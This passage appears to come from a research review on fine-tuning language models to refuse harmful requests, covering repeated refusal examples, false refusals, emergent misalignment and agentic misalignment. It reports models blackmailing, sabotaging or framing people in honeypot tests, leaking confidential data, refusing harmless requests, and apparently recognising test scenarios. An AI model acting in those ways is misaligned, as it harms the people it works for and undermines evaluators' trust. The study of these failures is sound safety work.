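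The other problem is that a behavior may depend on the wording that stays fixed during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins in every answer, always with the same system message (instructions that come before the user's request). The researchers then tested each model with different system messages. The further the training message moved the model's internal representation from its usual persona, the less the behavior carried over to other messages. So if a developer trains refusals under one unusual system message, the model may refuse mostly under that message.

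New cases take the most work to write, and their benefit is hard to measure separately because they usually bring new wording too. On the company tasks described earlier, O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered held-out loss by an average of 16%. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it by another 5.9%. Both increases added more varied wording along with more cases.

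Repeating a corpus that is already large and varied may add little. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested this by adding 219 million tokens of safety-related text near the end of pretraining, then scoring how much the model's refusals of harmful requests eroded after later training. The score, where lower is better, was 11.8 with ordinary web text, 7.9 with one pass over the safety text, and 7.2 with about 2.3 passes. One pass gave about 85% of the benefit of 2.3 passes with less than half as much training. Varied safety environments, which change the context and the case together, are more directly relevant to rare high-stakes conduct.

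### When the behavior spreads too far

A fine-tuned behavior can spread far beyond its training examples, and some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments where this was unwanted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The developer would want refusals to spread in a similar way, as long as the model did not start refusing harmless requests.

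In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. They trained each open model for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. When misalignment appeared, it did so after the model had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task.

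In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code by the eighth update, after about 1,000 examples, but showed no significant broad misalignment until it trained on the remaining 4,400. Those examples were all new to the model, so the number of updates and the number of unique examples rose together. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to continued training after the model has learned the task, but their design cannot show whether new examples are also necessary. A direct test would repeat the first 1,000 examples until the model had received as many updates as in the full run.

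*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect that repeats could have a similar effect. In most of the paper's experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules tested produced a model that behaved much better at the same or a lower training loss. Repetition also lowers training loss, but it can do so by making the model memorize exact answers, and the experiments did not separate memorization from learning the behavior.

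*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that even broad misalignment was stronger on prompts more similar to the training examples. The average correlation between misbehavior and a prompt's distance from the training data, measured in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, was −0.73. The format of the training data also considerably changed the strength of the effect. If refusals spread in the same way, varied chat refusals would help most with other chats and least with unfamiliar settings such as the ninth file.

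The number of examples needed may also depend on what the model already knows. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Those examples restored behavior the model had shown before, which is probably easier than teaching it something new.

### Errors, uniform style and cost

Rewriting can change the meaning of an example. Kimi Team compared each rewritten passage with its source to catch errors, but still lists factual accuracy, invented content and unintended toxicity as unsolved problems for synthetic data. In refusal examples, a small change to the request can reverse the right answer. If a rewrite turns a request to forge a prescription into a question about how pharmacists detect forgeries, but keeps the refusal, the new example trains the model to decline a harmless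 question.

Models that generate training data also tend to repeat themselves. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues put different unusual words into each prompt to encourage variety, but still got many duplicate questions. *MeMo* (2026) measured the overlap in three sets of generated questions and answers by compressing them, since repeated phrases compress well. The sets shrank by factors of 5.5 to 7, while ordinary English prose usually shrinks by a factor of two to three. Some of the overlap was intentional, because the method built later questions from earlier ones. For most models, accuracy peaked after two epochs, which the paper attributes to overfitting on this overlapping text. Uniform refusal wording could cause similar overfitting even when the prompts vary.

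The computing time needed for rewriting matters mainly in pretraining. *RePro* (2025) compares methods that would take between 727 and 63,360 hours to rewrite 72 billion tokens on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Rewriting with the fastest method improved a billion-parameter model more than using the same computing power for about four passes over the best original text. Rewriting 200 refusals 25 times each, at 40 tokens per refusal, produces only 200,000 tokens and would take about ten minutes on one H100 even with the slowest method. Having people check those 5,000 rewrites would cost far more.

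Rewriting an example, like copying it, covers only one case and preserves any mistake in the original decision. Rewording an annotator's mistaken refusal could do more harm than copying it, because the model would learn to give the same wrong answer however people phrase the question.

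## Repeated refusals in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions alone often leaves it willing to help with dangerous requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding a few hundred safety examples made models much safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests. A developer who copies 200 refusals until they make up 5% of the data could make the model safer, make it refuse harmless requests, or both.

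Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same safety examples to measure how the benefit grows with their number. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a random sample of the safety examples, then tested it on harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. About 58% of these attacks succeeded without safety examples, 51% with 50, 14% with 250, 9% with 500 and 7% with 1,000. A thousand examples made up 4.8% of the mixture, close to the developer's target, but 250 examples, or 1.2%, gave most of the benefit.

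False refusals became noticeably more common as the number of safety examples grew. Pham and colleagues measured them with XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023), a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Questions about cooking or arithmetic would not reveal this problem, because a model can answer them and still refuse anything that contains the word "kill".

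Some false refusals may come from mistakes in the safety examples. Pham and colleagues sorted Bianchi's examples with an automated classifier and found some refusals of harmless requests. In one, the user asks for research on the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the response warns that robbery is a serious crime. If the developer's 200 refusals include a mistake like this, copying gives it 26 times the influence.

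### How refusals attach to harmless words

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to refuse harmless ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the words in a dangerous request are harmless. In one of their examples, a user asks how to break into an office's locked filing cabinet and steal confidential documents. A model trained to refuse this request may come to associate refusing with filing cabinets, offices and documents, as well as with breaking in and stealing. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts of the request refusal triggers. The model may then refuse to explain how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

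Copying refusals could strengthen a trigger. Suppose the filing cabinet request is one of the developer's 200 refusals, and ten of the ordinary examples also mention filing cabinets. Before copying, 1 in 11 examples that mention a filing cabinet is a refusal, or 9%. If the developer includes each refusal 26 times, the proportion rises to 26 in 36, or 72%. "Filing cabinet" changes from a weak sign that the model should help to a fairly strong sign that it should refuse. Multiplying the loss on refusals by 26 would have the same effect on average.

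Xue and colleagues tested this account with a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been removed. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each dangerous training request, then rewrite the harmless versions at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original. At the third level, the filing cabinet request became a request to discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office.

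Before training, the model refused 4% of the harmless versions. After training with 20% of the loss weight on refusals and 80% on ordinary instructions, it refused 71%. The rate was about the same for close rewordings but fell to 45% at the third level. When trained only on refusals, the model refused all the harmless versions and 96% of the most distant rewrites. Putting more weight on refusals made them spread further into harmless requests. The experiment did not vary how often each refusal appeared, and the all-refusal run also removed the ordinary instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about copying.

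### Share and uniformity

Refusals tend to use the same phrases whatever the request. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied responses rather than requests, comparing three public collections of safety responses with ordinary responses, using about 100,000 from each source. One measure was the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences, which was 20.5% for the ordinary responses and 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% for the safety collections.

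They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. The rate of false refusals on XSTest was 63% with no safety data, 74% when it made up 10% of the mixture, and 84% at 40%. Above 40%, the rate did not rise steadily, but it reached 97% with only safety data.

These experiments varied the share of refusals, and the comparison of collections concerns how uniform their wording is, but neither varied the repeat count (R). Raising the share of refusals also lowered the share of ordinary instructions, which could have increased false refusals by itself. The starting false-refusal rate of 63% is hard to explain, since a pretrained model fine-tuned without safety examples should have little reason to refuse. Either most of the false refusals had another cause or the measure counts something other than plain refusals, so the increase is better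 evidence than the absolute rates.

Exact copies would make the developer's responses look even more uniform by the two-word measure. They increase the total number of two-word sequences without adding any new ones, so 26 copies of each response divide the score by 26. But they don't change how common each phrase is relative to the others. If the 200 refusals begin in 50 different ways, the 5,200 copies will too. Copying a varied set is therefore likely to cause less trouble than copying one in which every response begins with the same apology.

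Liu and colleagues also added a term to the loss to reduce false refusals. This raised the XSTest score from 0.51 to 0.86 (higher is better) and also raised scores on the safety tests. Liu and colleagues connect false refusals to the model's internal representations, which vary along fewer directions as the share of safety data grows. Their summary says the added term discourages this concentration, but the formula they give rewards it. The result therefore supports the method more than their explanation of why it works.

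### The stock opening sentence

A typical refusal has a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes false refusals. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples from Bianchi's collection, and varied only the structure of the safety responses. The table gives the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered on two tests of harmless requests that sound dangerous and two tests of dangerous requests.

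| Safety responses in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) | Dangerous (AdvBench) | Dangerous (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

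Removing the stock sentence greatly reduced false refusals but slightly increased answers to dangerous requests on one test. For example, a model trained on stock sentences and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Both refused to explain how to blow up a house. On harder tests that include disguised requests, the two kinds of training produced about equally safe models, which answered 21% and 20% of dangerous requests.

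A repeated opening can lead a model to refuse requests even when the opening itself doesn't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only response with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the XSTest requests and 46% of the OKTest requests. This is probably because the phrase appeared only in responses to dangerous requests, where a warning usually followed it. The model could learn to produce the phrase whenever a request contained a suspicious word, and then continue with a warning. With a fixed opening, the first word can determine whether the model answers, before it has written anything about the particular request.

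Further tests support this explanation. Kim and Kim looked for the words in each XSTest request that most affected the model's choice of first word. After training with the stock sentence, these were risky-sounding words in 61% of cases and words with little relevant meaning in another 30%. After training on reasons alone, they were relevant to the request's meaning in 99% of cases. Kim and Kim also tried adding the stock sentence only to responses to requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. When they instead added the sentence to responses to requests containing other risky words, the rate stayed at 88 to 90%.

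With 15 different refusal sentences instead of one, the model answered 55% of the harmless requests in both XSTest and OKTest. This closed half of the gap between using one fixed sentence and using none on XSTest, and about three-quarters of it on OKTest. For the developer, rewriting the first sentence of each refusal would be far less work than writing new cases. Removing the sentence and explaining the specific danger would probably help more. Generic reasons that could apply to any dangerous request did worse than reasons that named the action, so the explanation has to fit the request.

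### One refusal shown ten times

Repeating a single refusal has worked most clearly for repairing models that have lost their safety training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that already refused many dangerous requests, fine-tuned them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and then trained them for ten epochs on one refusal. In that example, the user asked how to bypass system security checks, and the response declined in two short sentences. The table gives the share of dangerous requests that each model answered.

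| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It also preserved useful skills from other fine-tuning. Llama trained on a mixture of database queries and harmful examples scored 97.3% at writing queries before the repair and 97.1% after.

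The table suggests that the single refusal restored earlier training rather than teaching the models to refuse for the first time. After the repair, each model answered dangerous requests slightly less often than it had before the damage. Mistral, for example, originally answered nearly a quarter of them and ended up answering about a sixth. If the example had taught refusal from nothing, the repaired rates would probably not follow the original ones so closely. This fits the earlier account of elicitation, in which training makes an existing ability more reliable.

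Some other successful examples support the same conclusion. In one, the user writes "Tell me something bad" and the assistant says it doesn't understand the question. Training on this pair for ten epochs also brought Llama's rate to zero. The pair contains no explicit refusal or explanation of what is dangerous, so it cannot have taught the model which requests to decline. The model's knowledge of which requests to decline must have survived the harmful training.

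The choice of example still mattered. On a damaged Llama 2 model, general refusals reduced the rate of harmful answers to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4% and one about personal financial advice at 15.2%. Zhang and colleagues had selected their main example from 256 candidates using a procedure designed to find the best repair, so a refusal picked at random could do worse.

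Every model in these experiments had safety training before the damage, so the results don't show what one refusal would do for a model that had never learned to refuse. Pham and colleagues found weak evidence that earlier training matters. With 50 random safety examples, the ordinary version of Llama 3 had a harmfulness score of 2.09 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the version already trained as an assistant scored 1.28. But the assistant version may have started with a lower score, and the safety examples were mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions instead of being used alone at the end.

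### Why a single refusal can change so much

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the shape of the gradient. For each weight matrix in the model, the gradient is another matrix of the same size. It is possible to write any matrix G as a sum of simple patterns,

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each pattern is a column of numbers (u) multiplied by a row of numbers (v), and σ gives its strength. With the patterns in order from strongest to weakest, the share of the gradient that the first k account for is

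(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (the sum of σ² over all patterns)

The 20 strongest patterns accounted for 86 to 95% of the gradient from a refusal, depending on the model, although matrices of this size can have thousands of patterns. A gradient made up of only a few patterns is called low-rank.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from their full set of 256 examples. The main directions of the two overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals therefore change the parameters in much the same way, and one can have most of the effect of many. Moving a damaged model along only the 20 strongest directions was enough to restore its safety.

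They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of updates needed is at most proportional to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log(starting excess loss ÷ target excess loss)

Here r measures how many directions matter to the curvature of the loss, ℓ is the greatest curvature, and μ describes how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. The number of parameters does not appear, which agrees with their experiments, where Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. But the proof concerns the loss on the refusal used in training, so it doesn't explain why the model then refuses other requests.

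The low rank alone does not show that refusals are special, because any short example has a low-rank gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so a 40-token example has a gradient of rank at most 40, whatever it teaches. The researchers would have to compare refusals with other examples of the same length. The overlap between refusals is more informative, but one model wrote all 256 responses, so part of the overlap may come from similar wording.

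If refusals share a direction, that would help explain why the repair worked and why too many copies are dangerous. Pushing the model further in that direction would make it more likely to refuse in general, without improving its judgment about when to refuse. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed the strength of the correction directly. Below a strength of 0.8, the damaged Llama 2 model still answered many dangerous requests, and above 1.2 it began to refuse harmless ones excessively.

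Apart from that observation, the experiments did not measure false refusals with a test such as XSTest. The repaired models still did well at mathematics, database queries and conversation summaries, so they had not begun to refuse everything. But these tasks contain few requests that sound dangerous, so a repaired model might do well on them and still refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process.

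### Choosing which refusals to use

Developers have several alternatives to repeating every refusal the same number of times. Studies of these alternatives used different models and tests, so their scores aren't comparable across studies, but most include a useful comparison within their own experiments.

The easiest alternative to repeating refusals is to choose them more carefully. Pham and colleagues kept only clear refusals of dangerous requests and sampled evenly across kinds of harm. With 150 of these examples, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27% for 150 random safety examples. Increasing the number of random examples from 150 to 250 lowered the success rate from 27% to 14%, so careful selection helped about as much as adding 50 random examples. At 1,000 examples, the difference between selected and random examples was less than one percentage point.

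This suggests copying refusals more often for kinds of harm that have few of them, and removing mistaken refusals before copying. Selecting examples does not remove the risk of false refusals, which still rose as the number of examples grew.

### Adding harmless near-matches

If the trigger account is right, a more direct remedy is to train the model on answers to harmless requests that contain the same triggers. In the filing cabinet example, adding 26 answered requests about filing cabinets would reduce refusals from 72% to 42% of the examples that mention one. Words such as "break into" and "steal" would remain strong signs that the model should refuse.

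Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on refusals together with either 248 near-matches of this kind or about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Ordinary use suffered much less with the near-matches.

| Test | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With near-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
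| Grade-school mathematics refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The table shows that refusals were still higher than before training on all three harmless sets, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought them below the original level. The method gave a much better trade-off between safety and helpfulness but did not eliminate the added refusals. The two runs also had very different amounts of harmless data, which may have changed how often each refusal repeated. The tests identified refusals by typical phrases, so they could misclassify an answer that contains an apology.

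The near-matches had to be close to the dangerous requests. With more distant rewrites, the model refused 55 to 60% of the ordinary chat requests, about as many as with ordinary instructions, and answered somewhat fewer dangerous requests. A developer who can write 200 more examples might therefore get more from pairing each refusal with a harmless near-match than from adding 200 refusals of the same kinds.

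The near-matches probably belong in the same training run as the refusals. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that later fine-tuning weakens a model's safety more when the new data resemble its original safety examples. Training on the near-matches alone afterwards could therefore undo some of what the model learned from the refusals.

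### Generating new examples instead of reusing old ones

A model with safety training can also write its own safety examples. In *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a model generated safety-related requests and then responded to them. A separate safety model checked the responses, and the researchers replaced unsafe ones with safe ones. The resulting examples made up 10% of the data in later fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine and other subjects. The method is called generative replay because the generated examples take the place of the original training data.

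One comparison comes close to testing repeated refusals against new ones. Allen AI published the training data for OLMo 2, so Fang and colleagues could reuse the model's original safety examples in later fine-tuning. When that fine-tuning included no safety data, 0.95% of the model's responses to safety tests were harmful. The rate was 0.60% with the original examples and 0.50% with newly generated ones. Old examples were nearly as good as new ones, at least for preserving a behavior the model already had. All three rates are so low that the result might differ for a less safe model.

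Generating examples contributed little by itself to the larger improvement in Llama 3. The rate of harmful responses was 6.3% without safety data and 5.9% with unprocessed generated examples. Removing the unsafe responses from those examples lowered the rate to 5.0%, while replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.6%. The examples that helped were those that corrected the model's mistakes. Before copying anything, the developer could test the current model on the 200 dangerous prompts and add extra copies of the ones it fails.

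When the researchers mixed in poor safety examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses rose to 31.6%. Using too many of the generated examples also increased harmful responses. When their share rose from 10% to 30% during training on mathematics, the rate of harmful responses on one test of disguised requests rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data introduced noise. There may also have been too few corrected responses to fill their usual half of the larger safety sample, so easier examples made up the shortfall.

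The study measured harmful responses and accuracy on the new subjects, but not false refusals. Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's score on one language test fell from 82% to 73%. A model that generates many similar refusals could also reproduce the problem of uniform openings, and the request filters would not prevent it.

### Refusals that include reasoning

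Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so training can show them how to reach a refusal as well as how to word it. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 41,000 dangerous requests and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each request using the relevant policy. GPT-4o graded the results, and the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000 examples from those with perfect scores.

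They trained five reasoning models on this set for five epochs, or about 40 updates with batches of 128. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 40 percentage points across four tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 55.7% to 94.6%. Scores on five reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1 points across the models, though they rose slightly for the largest one.

This shows that a small set of refusals, each used five times, can greatly improve safety without much loss of reasoning ability. The main comparison did not vary the number of epochs while holding the number of updates fixed, so we can't tell whether repetition was responsible. The models also gave safe responses to between 36% and 68% of the requests before this training, so they were not learning to refuse from scratch.

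The reasoning gives the model more to learn from than a stock sentence does. It covers what the user wants, which rule applies and why, much like the specific reasons that worked best for Kim and Kim. But the final answer may still be a stock refusal, and Kim and Kim report that stock sentences increased false refusals even in a control where the reasoning came first. The main results for STAR-1 cover safety and reasoning, so they don't show whether the models also learned to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

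### Dangerous requests unlike the training examples

Refusals also have to carry over to dangerous requests that look different from those in training, and the evidence suggests that they do so only partly. When Kim and Kim trained Llama on stock sentences and reasons, it answered 2% of direct dangerous requests. On four harder sets, which include requests disguised to get past refusals, it answered 11% to 27%.

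The models trained by Wang and colleagues show a smaller drop. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe responses to at most 1% of requests in each of two sets of direct requests, to 7% in a set of disguised requests, and to 13% in a set taken from real conversations. Training improved the results on every set, by amounts ranging from 57 percentage points on one of the direct sets to 18 on the real conversations. The sets also differ in length, subject and difficulty, so distance from the training data may explain only part of the pattern.

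Xue and colleagues controlled distance from the training data more carefully, but for harmless requests. False refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the wording moved away from the training data, which suggests that similarity helps determine when a model refuses. If the same is true of dangerous requests, repeating the 200 examples might strengthen refusals of similar requests but add less protection against less similar ones. The model may also refuse too many harmless requests that resemble the examples.

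A direct test would train a model to refuse a few dangerous requests, then measure how often it refuses others at varying distances from them. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) describes a suitable design, which uses 47 disguised requests for training and 2,999 for testing, and measures distance using the model's internal representations. The developer could run the test twice, once with 25 copies of each refusal and once with the same number of different refusals, and compare how quickly refusal declines with distance.

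The developer should also plot false refusals on harmless near-matches against the same distances. If correct and false refusals both rise near the training examples, the copies have made the model more likely to refuse requests containing certain words without making it better at recognizing danger. This test would cover only chat requests, which are probably much closer to the 200 examples than an instruction the model finds in a file while working alone.

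## Training for rare high-stakes conduct

An AI agent that works alone with a company's email and files may occasionally have a chance to do serious harm. For example, it might read in one message that an engineer is about to shut it down and in another that he is having an affair, and then try to blackmail him. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues tested AI models in fictional scenarios like this, and models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail or other harmful acts, which researchers call agentic misalignment.

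High-stakes situations are rare in ordinary use, and no developer can list them all. A developer who knows of only a few might train heavily on those. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Anthropic's Claude models and compared it with training on very different material.

Many of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before the blackmail scenarios became public. Its safety training was almost entirely chats without tools such as email. The researchers think this gap mainly caused the problem. With little relevant safety training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test involving cancer research, it committed sabotage more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct apparently depended on the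 name.

### Refusing the bait, with and without reasons

The main measure was the model's average rate of misconduct on three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. They gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave.

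| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right decision, in scenarios much like the test, removed only about a third of the misconduct. To get better training responses from Claude, the researchers added instructions to the system message, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, then deleted them before training. In the new responses, the assistant made the same decisions but spent more of each response on its ethical obligations. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples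 doesn't explain the improvement.

Training on responses without ethical reasons likely gave a weak result in part because fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the whole response, and the decision takes up only a sentence or two. In one published response of this kind, an assistant that inspects boats reasons at length about how unsafe a rival system is and how much depends on beating it, and declines to sabotage the rival only at the end. A model trained on this text gets far more practice at weighing its own goals than at turning down a chance to sabotage a rival.

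*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a case where such training made conduct worse. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs before fine-tuning and in about 24% after fine-tuning on agent transcripts filtered to leave only harmless actions. The rate was about the same after training on the unfiltered transcripts. Training on transcripts written to be harmless from the start also raised the leak rate, to 15.5%, so part of the increase may come from training on artificial tool use in general.

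### Advice that resembles the test much less

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example the researchers picked at random, a security architect at an electricity company says that attacks on the grid are moving faster than staff can approve countermeasures, and asks how much the automatic defenses should be able to do without approval. Claude discusses ways to speed up approval but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. If every conversation were this long, 3 million tokens would be roughly 2,500 conversations.

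The advice set matched the largest honeypot set with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. The models trained on honeypots did less well on this assessment, although their training data was much closer to the three tests.

The advice worked partly because of how its answers were written, not just because it differed from the test. To make each example, Claude wrote a dilemma, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document describing Claude's values and character. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped revising the dilemmas, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with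 no added training. A developer with 200 refusals might gain more from rewriting each response against a written policy than from repeating it in training, although nobody has compared the two directly.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports similar results from training Gemini 3 Flash on advice conversations made in much the same way. Scores improved on four safety tests chosen to differ from the training data, including two in which the model used tools.

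The team also found two ways that such training can go wrong. In an early version, many examples showed the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable alone, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Training without tool calls also sometimes made the model worse at using tools. A model that can no longer send email can't send a blackmail message, so it can pass a honeypot test simply because it has lost that skill. Google DeepMind reduced the damage by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data.

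### The same requests with unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the context of existing examples. They started with harmful requests used in reinforcement learning, most of which had a short system message or none. They kept each request the same but made the system messages longer and more varied, and added definitions of tools the model could call. None of the tools helped with the requests.

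Misconduct on the honeypots fell faster during training when these examples were included. The results section describes the gain as small but significant, although the introduction calls it substantial. The tools and the system messages changed together, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

A developer with 200 chat refusals could easily place the same dangerous requests in many different settings. The examples would still not show the model working alone, because every one has a user asking for something.

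Reinforcement learning may also generalize more broadly when the training situations are more varied. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used realistic scenarios designed to teach beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training scenarios didn't cover.

### When training on the test hides a problem

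Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the artificial honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this and thought the problem was nearly solved. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but it points in the same direction.

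A model may also learn to recognize the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, on honeypot scenarios, the model's internal representations related to fake or fictional content grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed such representations, misaligned behavior sometimes increased, mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions. Even then, the model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so recognizing the test explains only part of its improvement over those two. These results do not show that training on honeypots caused the recognition.

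Well-known tests also stop being informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four current models from different companies never took the harmful action in published scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, and calls for harder, less widely known scenarios. Similarly, a developer who adds refusals set in the ninth file to the training data can no longer use that setting to test whether chat refusals carry over, and has to test with another kind of unfamiliar situation.

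### Documents and stories about how an AI behaves

The other approach Kutasov and colleagues tested was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means training on generated text that resembles pretraining data. The documents might be blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discuss how Claude behaves and why. They contain no conversation for the model to continue as the assistant.

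Earlier work had shown that SDF can teach models facts that they then use. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on documents containing false claims, such as that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When asked to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, a model took the hotter ovens into account. The new beliefs usually survived arguments against them, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were less stable.

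To produce varied documents, Claude listed about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. Another copy of Claude rewrote every draft. The researchers also added fictional stories about AIs that act well, in which the narrator describes the AI's reasons and state of mind. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed only ordinary difficult conversations.

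Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It is unclear whether the focus on psychological health in many of the stories mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. Adding more text still helped at 350 million tokens. The fall to 19% isn't directly comparable to the fall from 22% to 1% with advice conversations, because the two experiments used different tests and started from models at different stages of training.

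Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning, using a smaller Claude model. Models trained on the documents started better than a model that wasn't, and they kept their advantage. This was a favorable test because the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness.

### Documents that explain later examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) propose why documents and examples work well together. A set of examples usually fits several rules, and documents that explain the examples can indicate which rule the model should learn.

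In one experiment, two models read documents that gave different reasons for their cheese preferences. The first model's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both models then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first model was more likely to favor affordable art and transport, and the second was more likely to take pro-American positions on politics.

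They then applied the method to agentic misalignment. The documents, totaling 41 million tokens, discussed a specification of how the model should think about its own replacement, including why fear of being shut down can distort its judgment. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. The table shows how often it then did something harmful.

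| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

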